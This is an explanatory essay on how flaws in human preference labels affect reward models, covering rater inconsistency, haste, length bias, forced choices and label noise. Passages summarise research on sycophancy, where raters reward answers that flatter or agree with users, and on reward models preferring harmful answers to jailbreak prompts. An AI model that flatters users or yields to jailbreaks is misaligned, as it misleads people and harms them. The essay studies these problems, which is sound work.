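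This analysis, however, measures each rater's consistency by taking all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and dividing the variation in the rater's scores by the variation expected in a random set of that rater's scores. No prompt appears twice, so a rater counts as inconsistent for giving different scores to different prompts on the same theme.

Much of the link with leniency could arise because scores are capped at 100. A strict rater might give five prompts on one theme 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, while a more lenient rater gives them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The lenient rater's scores have about 30 times the variance because the strict rater's are already close to the cap. Yet both might give exactly the same scores a week later, and the lenient rater may be drawing finer distinctions. Dividing by each rater's overall variation corrects for some of this, but not for a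 strict rater who scores harmless prompts near 0 and everything on a harmful theme near 100.

The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%, or report how many verdicts would change if one removed a random half of the raters. Since the two halves differ by 13 points on average, some verdicts near the line were bound to change. These changes show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the stricter raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

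### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one answer labeled as their selection and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%). Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

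In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu's analysis of the written explanations suggests that the original choices were not entirely arbitrary. Wu used language models for most of the sorting and traced only 21% of the explanations to the swapped answer. Another 34.5% matched the answer the participant had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Participants whose explanations matched their real choice seem to have remembered what they liked and written about it without reading the page closely. Nine participants who had never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed it and kept quiet.

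People can also forget a choice they made for a reason. Someone who picks the clearer of two explanations may not remember its wording a moment later, especially after a string of similar pairs. Many of these pairs were probably close, since participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. To show that the choices were arbitrary, Wu would have had to present the same pairs again and see whether people chose differently, which Wu lists as future work.

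Wu argues that unnoticed swaps corrupt the training signal, and separately trains reward models on deliberately swapped labels. In ordinary data collection, however, the platform records the first click and nobody swaps it. The experiment is more informative about written explanations, because if a rater can sincerely defend an answer they rejected, a fluent justification is poor evidence of a careful choice.

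### What an unstable choice can still reveal

Suppose a rater would choose one answer over another three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a measurable weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model represents it as a score gap of 1.1. Yet this rater would make the same choice twice in a row only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which is below the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A low repeat rate therefore does not prove that people lack preferences.

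Agreeing with themselves 68% of the time doesn't prove that raters have preferences on most pairs. They would reach 68% if they favored one response four to one on every pair, or if they had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest. Distinguishing these possibilities would require asking raters about each pair at least four times.

Random guessing may matter less than it seems when a reward model learns from many labels, because the guesses split evenly and leave the two answers with equal scores, which is correct if nobody prefers either. Ghafouri and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn about choices that vary with wording or the order of presentation. A rater with no opinion who tends to click on the longer answer is also a bigger concern than one who guesses at random. Asking that rater again won't expose the habit, because the longer answer will still be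 longer.

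## What do haste and low effort do to a judgement?

A rater who picks the longer of two answers may have run out of time, may not have read them properly, or may like long answers. The preference label is the same in each case. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain why people who decide faster make more mistakes, helps isolate the effect of haste. In this model, haste by itself only weakens the signal in the labels, but haste combined with a misleading first impression can reverse it.

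### How haste weakens a choice

The model treats a choice between two options as a running tally of evidence. Suppose a rater compares the earlier pair, the short correct answer A and the long, confident answer B with its hidden error. The tally starts at zero, rises when the rater notices something in A's favour, and falls when they notice something in B's favour. The rater chooses A when the tally reaches +b, or B when it reaches −b.

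The tally moves erratically because some of what the rater notices is misleading. On average it rises at a rate v, the drift, which is high when A is obviously better and close to zero when the answers are about equally good. The boundary b is the amount of evidence the rater requires before committing. A rater under time pressure requires less, so b falls.

If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance of choosing the better answer is

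P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vb))

Let v be 0.5. A patient rater with b = 2 chooses A with probability 0.88, while a hurried rater with b = 0.75 chooses it with probability 0.68. The hurried rater is between five and six times as fast on average.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the drift-diffusion model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, with a score gap of 2vb, if one ignores how long the choice took. A reward model trained on patient raters' choices would score A 2 points above B, while one trained on hurried raters' choices would score it 0.75 points above. The order is right in both cases, and enough labels from hurried raters would establish it beyond doubt.

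The size of the gap is less trustworthy, because it depends on the raters' patience as well as on the answers. Two groups with the same opinion of A and B would produce different gaps if one group worked faster. Response times could help separate the effect of patience from that of the answers, so Echenique and colleagues propose using them alongside the labels, as do Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Standard preference datasets don't include response times.

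### When the worse answer has a head start

So far the rater has begun with an open mind. But B is visibly longer, and a rater who associates length with effort may favour it before reading a word. In the model, this means that the tally starts below zero. If B has a head start of s, the chance of choosing A becomes

P(A) = (1 − e^(−2v(b − s))) / (1 − e^(−4vb))

With s = 0.5 and everything else as before, the four cases are:

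| Chance of choosing the better answer, A | Patient rater (b = 2) | Hurried rater (b = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| No initial lean | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Starts 0.5 towards B | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The head start lowers the patient rater's accuracy by 9 percentage points and the hurried rater's by 40. It is the same size for both, but it covers a quarter of the patient rater's distance to the boundary for B and two-thirds of the hurried rater's. The patient rater usually reads enough to overcome the first impression, but the hurried rater often clicks on B before that happens.

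Out of 100 hurried raters, 72 would choose B, almost the same split as in the earlier example. A reward model trained on their choices would score B about 0.9 points higher, and more labels from the same raters would only make this estimate more precise. With these numbers, the majority preference reverses when b falls below about 1.1. If raters were already near that threshold, a modest cut in the time allowed could change which answer wins.

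### What supports the model

The model above uses invented numbers, and the experiments behind it involve much simpler choices than a rater's. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had eight Caltech students choose between snack foods that they had already rated. The students chose the food they had rated higher 83.2% of the time when told to wait until they were sure, and 75.7% of the time when told to be as quick as possible. The researchers traced the change to lower boundaries and to the noise in the drift. The effect varied considerably between students, and two of the eight became more accurate under pressure.

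The evidence on head starts comes from Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*. They asked 102 people to make 200 decisions about dividing money with a stranger, such as whether to keep 95 and give 18 or keep 85 and give 21. In one block people had two seconds to choose, and in another they had to look at the options for ten seconds first.

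When rushed, generous people became more generous and selfish people became more selfish. Chen and Krajbich explain this by supposing that people begin closer to the option they usually choose, and that this starting point matters more when the decision boundaries are narrow, meaning that people need less evidence to choose. If everyone had started midway between the options, haste should have pushed their choices towards an even split.

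This experiment supports the mechanism in the table but not the table's most alarming entry, the reversal to 0.28. The participants' head starts matched their preferences, so haste exaggerated what they would have done anyway. The same equations predict a reversal when the first impression opposes the preference, but the experiment did not test that case.

*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* offers a rival explanation. As its title indicates, it attributes the effects of haste to what people attend to first. The two explanations would often have similar consequences for raters. For example, someone who looks at the headings and bullet points first, and then runs out of time, will judge mostly by them.

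A bigger worry is that the diffusion model is designed for choices that take less than about a second and a half, according to *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, though *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* cites a successful use on a task lasting several seconds. A rater with ten minutes has to read, remember, perhaps look something up and then weigh several qualities against one another. A single tally with a constant drift is unlikely to describe all of that, because the error in B may contribute nothing for four minutes and then decide the judgement at once.

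Haste may reduce the drift as well as lower the boundary. *Vision for the blind* lists several studies in which telling people to hurry reduced the estimated drift, as if they were getting poorer evidence from what they looked at. The same seems likely for raters, who will skim a long answer if they are short of time. If skimming halved the drift in the example, the hurried rater's chance of choosing A would fall from 0.68 to 0.59 without a head start, and from 0.28 to 0.22 with one.

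The numbers in the table are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many labels a five-minute limit would spoil. The qualitative point is more robust because it requires only that first impressions form before careful reading and that careful reading takes time.

### Raters who settle for the first acceptable answer

Some raters have enough time and don't use it. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, tested 20 people on a visual task at five levels of speed. They found patterns in response times that the diffusion model could not reproduce by changing only its boundary, the amount of evidence it requires before a response. A reply, *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model*, argues that some of the responses were too fast to have involved a decision.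 The model fitted the data well once it allowed for a share of pure guesses. On this view, hurried responses can be a mix of real judgements made on less evidence and pure guesses.

Survey researchers use a broader term for low effort, "satisficing". Jon Krosnick took the word from the economist Herbert Simon to describe respondents who give the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. To answer properly, a respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, weigh it up and report the result. People who satisfice do some of these steps carelessly or skip them. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a task is difficult and when respondents have less ability or little motivation to do it.

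A rater's job often meets all three conditions. Raters satisfice when they read B, find it fluent and relevant, and glance at A only to confirm that it is shorter, or when they pick whichever answer looks more thorough. Paying per task encourages this, because each extra minute of reading lowers the rater's hourly wage.

How much harm raters do when they don't read the answers depends on how they choose instead. Suppose that 10% of raters never read and always click on the longer answer, B. If the other raters are careful and choose A 88% of the time, A's overall share falls to 79%. The reward model still learns that A is better, but by a smaller margin. On a closer pair, where careful raters choose A 55% of the time, A's share falls to 49.5%, and the model learns that B is better. If the careless 10% clicked at random on that pair, A would stay ahead with 54.5%.

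Longer time limits would do little to reduce this kind of error. A rater who stops at the first acceptable answer after two minutes will probably do so whether the limit is five minutes or twenty.

### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is a better test of how time affects judgements about text. The researchers asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Each participant received seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and had to write an essay justifying their decision. The researchers randomly gave each person either 10 or 30 minutes. In an earlier trial with no limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Pay worked out at $12 an hour in both groups.

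Among participants who had no AI to help them, those with thirty minutes scored 5.76 on the essay and those with ten scored 2.75. This gap overstates how much extra time improves judgement, because the score is mostly a count of valid arguments and references, which take time to type. A later quiz is closer to a rater's work, because participants had to judge how relevant and trustworthy each document was and which side it supported. The group with thirty minutes got 45.3% of these judgements right, compared with 36.9% for the group with ten.

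Tripling the time improved people's ability to assess what they had read, but the improvement was fairly small, and even then they got more than half of the judgements wrong. Documents that a participant hadn't read counted as wrong, which is reasonable because a hurried rater may not read everything either. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same. If raters are similar, asking them whether they had enough time to think may not reveal much.

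Other participants could consult a chatbot. Having it for the first third of the session appeared to help people with ten minutes, whose essays averaged 3.80, but those with thirty minutes averaged only 4.51. The extra twenty minutes added three points for people working alone and 0.7 for those who began with the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues found no statistically significant harm to essays from early access when time was ample, only a trend in that direction. Still, the pattern is awkward for any firm that tells its raters to ask a chatbot when unsure and expects longer tasks to bring more careful thought.

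None of the participants chose between two AI answers, so the experiment yielded no preference labels. A direct test of the effect on reward models would randomly assign raters to different time limits or rates of pay, have them all compare the same pairs of answers, and train a separate model on each group's labels. Comparing these models with careful expert judgements would show whether the hurried group's model was merely less certain or ranked answers differently.

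### Which cues attract raters

The head start in the model matters only if raters are drawn to something other than quality. Length is the most familiar candidate. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that always choosing the longer answer would match the human labels in public datasets somewhat more often than chance. This preference for length is small, and some of it must be justified, because an answer with more in it is often better.

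Long answers might also win because their mistakes are harder to spot, and *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. The study showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an explanation and conclusion written by ChatGPT, and asked whether the AI was correct. In seven cases the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. The estimated chance of catching the error was lowest for short responses (25%), highest for medium ones (54%) and 31% for long ones.

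The results don't support a simple rule that longer answers conceal more, and they aren't strong evidence that a medium length is ideal. The seven faulty responses were divided among three lengths, so each figure rests on two or three problems, and one unusually easy problem could account for the peak. The confidence intervals are wide (36% to 71% for medium responses and 17% to 49% for long ones). The longest response had only 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues did not separate length from reading time. They collected verdicts on single responses and no preference labels.

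Participants missed many errors at every length, even though they earned $70 an hour and the conclusion contradicted the reasoning directly above it. When the AI was right, they agreed with it between 71% and 81% of the time, so many of them seem to have assumed from the start that it was correct. A rater comparing two answers has one advantage, because a disagreement between the answers is a sign that at least one of them may be wrong.

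A confident tone is a clearer case of bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in a more or less assertive style, then compared the factual errors crowdworkers reported with those they found themselves. The crowdworkers missed more of the errors in assertive answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people trusted an AI's answer more when it came with a longer explanation, even though the longer explanations were no more accurate.

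Raters also reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature had a large effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), participants talked to an AI about personal conflicts and rated its replies as better when it took their side.

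The effect of flattery on a rater probably depends on whose conversation they are judging. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves, so when the model agreed with the user, it was agreeing with the rater. A contractor reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to feel flattered and may find the same reply embarrassing.

Formatting is harder to classify. Raters notice it, but the study of diverging preferences suggests that they often disagree about lists and headings, so formatting can't bias them all in the same direction. It may incline a hurried rater towards the tidier answer but annoy one who wanted a paragraph.

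### Is a preference for length a mistake?

A rater who prefers the longer answer may be telling the developer something true about what people like. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists verbosity among the common sources of error in preference data, but also notes that one user may welcome detail that another finds excessive. Developers who treat every preference for length as a bias and remove it may end up with a model that is terse with people who wanted help.

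This objection is right about length in general. It is much weaker for an assertive tone, at least when raters are checking an answer for errors. Stating a falsehood firmly doesn't make it true, so a rater who reports fewer errors in the firmer version has failed by their own standard. Agreement with the user falls in between, because people can reasonably want sympathy about a quarrel but not confirmation of a false belief.

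The drift-diffusion model suggests a way to tell taste from error when they look alike. A first impression shifts the starting point, so its influence should fade when raters take longer. In the example, the chance of choosing A rises from 0.28 to 0.79 with more time. But if a rater truly values length, it counts as evidence for B throughout the reading and changes the drift. Suppose length outweighs the error and turns the drift from 0.5 to −0.2, with no head start. Then the chance of choosing A is 0.43 for a hurried rater and 0.31 for a patient one, so more time makes this rater choose the longer answer more consistently.

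A developer could give raters the same pairs with more time and see whether their choices change. If they choose the longer answers less often, the original labels reflected haste and the developer should trust the slower ones. If they choose the longer answers more often, the reason is less certain. The raters may like detail, or they may be unable to find the error however long they look, so that extra time only gives them more opportunity to be impressed. To find out which, the developer would have to tell the raters about the error and ask whether they still preferred B.

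## What is lost when raters can only pick between two answers?

A rater who finds an error in answer B can report it only by choosing answer A. If A contains the same error, the rater can't report it at all. Giving raters more time or better pay wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from the format of the question.

### Faults that both answers share

Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and both answers recommend the same dangerous dose. Clear organisation is worth 1 point, the dose costs 5, and only one answer is well organised. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater chooses the organised answer depends on

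gap = (1 − 5) − (0 − 5) = 1

The two fives cancel, so the organised answer wins 73% of the time, just as it would if both doses were safe. No number of labels on this pair can show that the doses are unsafe. In statistical terms, the labels identify differences between scores but not their level.

A choice between two answers doesn't show whether both share a fault, such as a dangerous dose, but this is often harmless. The policy only has to learn which answers to a prompt are better than others, and adding 5 to every answer's reward doesn't change that. The reward model can also learn about the dose from other pairs, in which a safe dose competes with a dangerous one. It misses the fault only if nearly every candidate answer has it, but the usual way of collecting data makes this more likely. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, explains that developers want comparisons between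 answers from the model they are training or its close relatives. Closely related models will tend to make the same mistakes.

The missing level of quality matters more when someone wants to know whether an answer is good, not just better than another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset and the reward models trained on it. One of these models gave scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.7. No point on that scale means "good enough", so a developer can use the scores to pick the best of ten answers to a prompt but not to discard every answer below a fixed standard.

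Labels also don't record how much an improvement matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two versions of a model. One corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other slightly improves the style of the answers to two other prompts. The second version wins two comparisons out of three. Developers can't always have both improvements, because training that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. In one training run they followed, the loss fell overall but rose on 27% of the examples they tracked. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always choose the best model.

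Vote shares don't reliably show how strong a preference is, though a defender of the Bradley-Terry model could argue that they do. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and about the same share would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Most pairs also have only one label, so they have no vote share.

### When neither answer deserves to win

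A user in Anthropic's dataset wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Most people would call this a tie, but the dataset records one answer as the winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) report in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that ten reward models trained on this data scored the two answers, on average, 0.003 points apart.

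To work out what a forced choice does to the scores, Liu and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties:

P(A wins) = e^gap / (e^gap + θ)

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θ · e^gap)

Here the gap is A's score minus B's, θ sets how readily raters call a tie, and ties make up the remaining probability. With θ at 2, a third of raters would call two equally good answers a tie. If A is 1 point better, 57.6% of raters prefer A, 15.5% prefer B and 26.9% see no difference. If the undecided raters have to choose and toss a coin, A's share rises to 71.0%. The reward model still ranks A above B but learns a slightly smaller gap, 0.90 instead of 1.

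It is optimistic to assume that undecided raters choose at random. If they all click on the longer answer and that happens to be B, A's lead falls to 0.31. If the two answers are equally good, the same habit gives the longer one a lead of 0.69. Most of the damage from forcing a choice therefore comes from biases such as a preference for length. It is unclear how often real raters behave this way. Liu and colleagues found that training with ties gave better results, but AI models supplied the ties because human datasets with ties are scarce.

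NVIDIA gave its raters no way to call two answers equally good. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look more closely at small differences. Their concern is reasonable, since a tie button is also the quickest option for a rater who hasn't read either answer.

NVIDIA's raters could mark both answers as invalid. The team excluded these verdicts from training, and for the later dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), they removed a pair if even one rater gave this verdict. This keeps meaningless choices out of the data, but the reward model gets no signal that both answers were bad. The people who checked results for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose a tie or an option that combined "both bad" with "cannot judge". Splitting that combined option in two would be better,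 because it would show whether a better model or a different rater is needed.

### Raters who judge by different criteria

Raters may choose the same answer for different reasons, or different answers because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's income or their reading of the instructions. They prove that a reward model fitted to such choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats another answer. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair equally likely to come up.

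Borda count can differ sharply from average benefit. Suppose one answer helps 60% of raters by 1 point and harms the other 40% by 5, while a bland alternative neither helps nor harms anyone. If every rater votes for whichever is better for them, the first answer wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. But its average benefit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so raters would be better off on average with the bland answer.

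More labels can't fix this. If the answer had helped 60% by 5 points and harmed 40% by 1, its average value would have been +2.6, but the votes would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students then miss information they badly need, just to save the majority a little reading.

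Inconsistent raters would make the outcome less bad. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they are more likely to pick the answer they like less when their preference is mild than when it is strong. Those whom the answer helps by 1 point then choose it 73% of the time, and those whom it harms by 5 almost never do. Its share falls to 44%, and the bland answer wins, as it should. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies this kind of loss more generally, comparing the best average benefit a policy could achieve with the average benefit actually achieved. It also assumes that choices are partly random, which allows much stronger guarantees than assuming that everyone always votes for their favourite. But a developer can't count on this randomness, since raters careful enough to act on every mild preference would restore the 60% majority.

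With three answers, the winner can also depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its Borda count is 0.7 and the reward model ranks it first. A would still win a head-to-head vote against either rival, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose such an answer among the known failures of Borda count. Yet B is arguably the better compromise, because nobody ranks it last. The stronger objection is that removing C, which nobody ranks first, would make A the winner.

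C also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops to 0.4 and A wins. Organised groups of users are more likely to do this than hired raters who work alone and don't know how others will vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count ranks answers by average benefit when the hidden influences act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. It can fail to do so when an answer matters much more to some people than to others, or when raters apply different standards. The researchers also point out that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

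In Anthropic's early dataset, raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matches raters' choices on helpfulness |
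|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time, because it had no information about which standard applied. Anthropic had recorded the two kinds of label separately, so a developer could train one model on each. But a rater who gives a single overall verdict combines the standards in their head, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a range of scores instead of one, because standard models don't show when people are divided. In their work on diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that standard models reward decisive choices about as much on pairs that split the raters as on pairs where raters agreed.

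### Answers that are too alike

Raters who must pick between two answers can't record that they wanted a different one. For example, when a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, one rater may want an answer that draws on the rater's faith and another may want a secular one. If both answers are secular, the religious rater picks the kinder one, and the label doesn't show that they wanted a religious answer.

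*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this might be by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a language model's default, and the researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. The main scales ran from traditional to secular values and from valuing security to valuing self-expression.

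People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, and the answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. By their estimate, these answers fit only 41% of people's preferences. The exact figure is uncertain because an AI judge sorted the models' answers, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on examples with known labels. The lack of variety is still clear. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Raising the randomness of the model's word choices did not reliably help.

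Zhang, Milli and colleagues got better results by asking one model to write four answers at once that represented "diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether training could pick up a preference for a particular value. An AI judge acted as a rater who always chose the answer closest to, say, traditional values. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, fine-tuned models beat the original model at expressing that value only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on the deliberately varied candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that even a perfectly consistent rater can have little effect on training if the options are too similar. The same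 AI judge supplied the labels and marked the results, so the test doesn't show that real users would prefer the new models.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Raters chose among four answers on each turn of a conversation. On the first turn, three answers came from the new method and one was a default answer. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on them.

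Lambert advises collecting labels on the kind of answer the policy would normally write, and varied candidates look less like that. Answers that reflect diverse values can also share a factual error, so all four could still recommend the wrong dose.

### Mistaking what was on offer

Labels on similar answers become misleading if a developer forgets how little choice the rater had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

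The error comes from the formula by which a robot infers what someone values:

P(choice) = e^(β · value of the choice) / sum of e^(β · value) over every available option

where β is how reliably the person picks the best option. The sum in the denominator runs over everything the person could have chosen. If the robot puts the wrong options there, it draws the wrong conclusion from a perfectly sensible choice.

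Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people choosing routes across small grids that contained lava. The harm varied enormously. The median mistake about the options did no harm, and the effects of some kinds of mistake cancelled out on average. The worst cases arose when the robot wrongly believed that the best route was available to the person, who also had options that the robot didn't know about. The person's choice could then be the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that they preferred a long route through lava.

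Preference labels can have this problem too. The platform records both answers, but the rater may not have read both. Someone who runs out of time halfway through the second answer is like the shopper, yet the Bradley-Terry model treats their choice as a judgement of the whole text. A developer can also make this mistake when interpreting the data. Secular answers may win most comparisons because raters seldom see any other kind, so it would be wrong to infer that users have considered religious answers and rejected them.

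### What richer labels recover

Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference scored each answer in a pair on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded differences that the scores missed.

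Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of this data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two answers higher.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| All five scores | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores alone | 93.0 |
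| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Strength ratings helped a little, and combining scores with choices helped a little more. The strength ratings helped when pairs with stronger preferences were given more weight, but requiring a wider gap between the model's scores for the two answers in those pairs left the overall score at 91.5. Written reasons did not help. Models that learned to write a reason before choosing scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for models that learned to state only the choice in the same format. The dataset was small and the reasons were free-form, so a more structured version might do better.

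These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. In their later paper, Wang and colleagues dropped RewardBench, partly because the best models scored above 95% and partly because GPT-4 had supplied some of the answers counted as correct. The benchmark also tests only whether a model picks the better of two answers. The main reasons to collect separate scores are to help a developer notice when both answers are wrong and when raters cared more about style than accuracy, and RewardBench can't show whether the scores help with either.

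*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) shows how ratings could restore the missing level. The researchers treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose score marks the line between favourable and unfavourable. Raters who marked down both answers about the medicine would push both scores below that line, even if the gap between them stayed the same. Using simulated data and a fixed budget, they found that collecting both ratings and comparisons could beat collecting either alone when the aim was to rank the best items correctly.

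Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. One rater gave a high value to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real explanation of data structures. In another case, the value was close to zero because both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, and a model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. So the amounts contain information that choices lack. It is less certain that they measure what matters, since nobody paid anything and the model was tested only on predicting more judgements of the same kind.

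### The case for a simple choice

Raters can pick the better of two answers without agreeing on what "much better" means. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, raters from one supplier, Scale AI, mostly called one answer "better", while those from another, Translated, tended to report slight preferences or near-ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though Translated's raters also had different and possibly easier prompts. If the supplier is the cause, a reward model that gives strong preferences more weight is partly learning which company supplied the ratings.

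Comparisons also avoid some problems with scoring answers one at a time, such as grade inflation and too many items at the top of the scale. Most published studies favour comparisons for such reasons, according to Fageot and colleagues. Speed is a weaker argument for comparisons, because a rater has to read two answers to compare them but only one to score it. Adding a strength rating after reading both also takes little time. Whitfill and Slocum's raters reported that naming an amount made each comparison only about 6% to 10% slower.

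Researchers can correct for different uses of a scale by dividing each rater's amounts by their usual spread, as Whitfill and Slocum do. This gives someone who names large sums for everything the same weight as someone who names small ones. But some people give larger numbers because they have more at stake. If the students who need a Pell Grant care more about every answer on college costs, the correction shrinks their numbers too, and the majority's mild preference may win again. Buttons for "tie" and "both unacceptable" avoid most of this difficulty because raters don't have to say how much anything matters, though they would still need a common idea of what is acceptable.

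## When do rating errors average out, and when does the reward model learn them?

A reward model can learn the right order of answers even when raters click on the wrong one by accident surprisingly often. But it can learn the wrong order if a much smaller share of raters always click on the longer answer, and more labels then only make the mistake look more certain. Both results follow from simple arithmetic, and researchers have tested parts of them by corrupting labels on purpose and training reward models on the result.

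### Labels that flip at random

Suppose that raters would choose A over B with probability P on considered judgement, but a share ε of the labels flips at random, through slips of the mouse or moments of inattention. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A that did not flip or a vote for B that did:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, a preference of 0.90 appears in the data as 0.74, while an even split stays even. Every lead shrinks to 60% of its size, but the preferred response stays ahead, as it does for any ε below 0.5. An ε of 0.2 is plausible, since *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), which assumes noise of this kind, says that over 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be noisy.

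A reward model fitted to these labels would still rank A first, but by about 1 point instead of 2.2.

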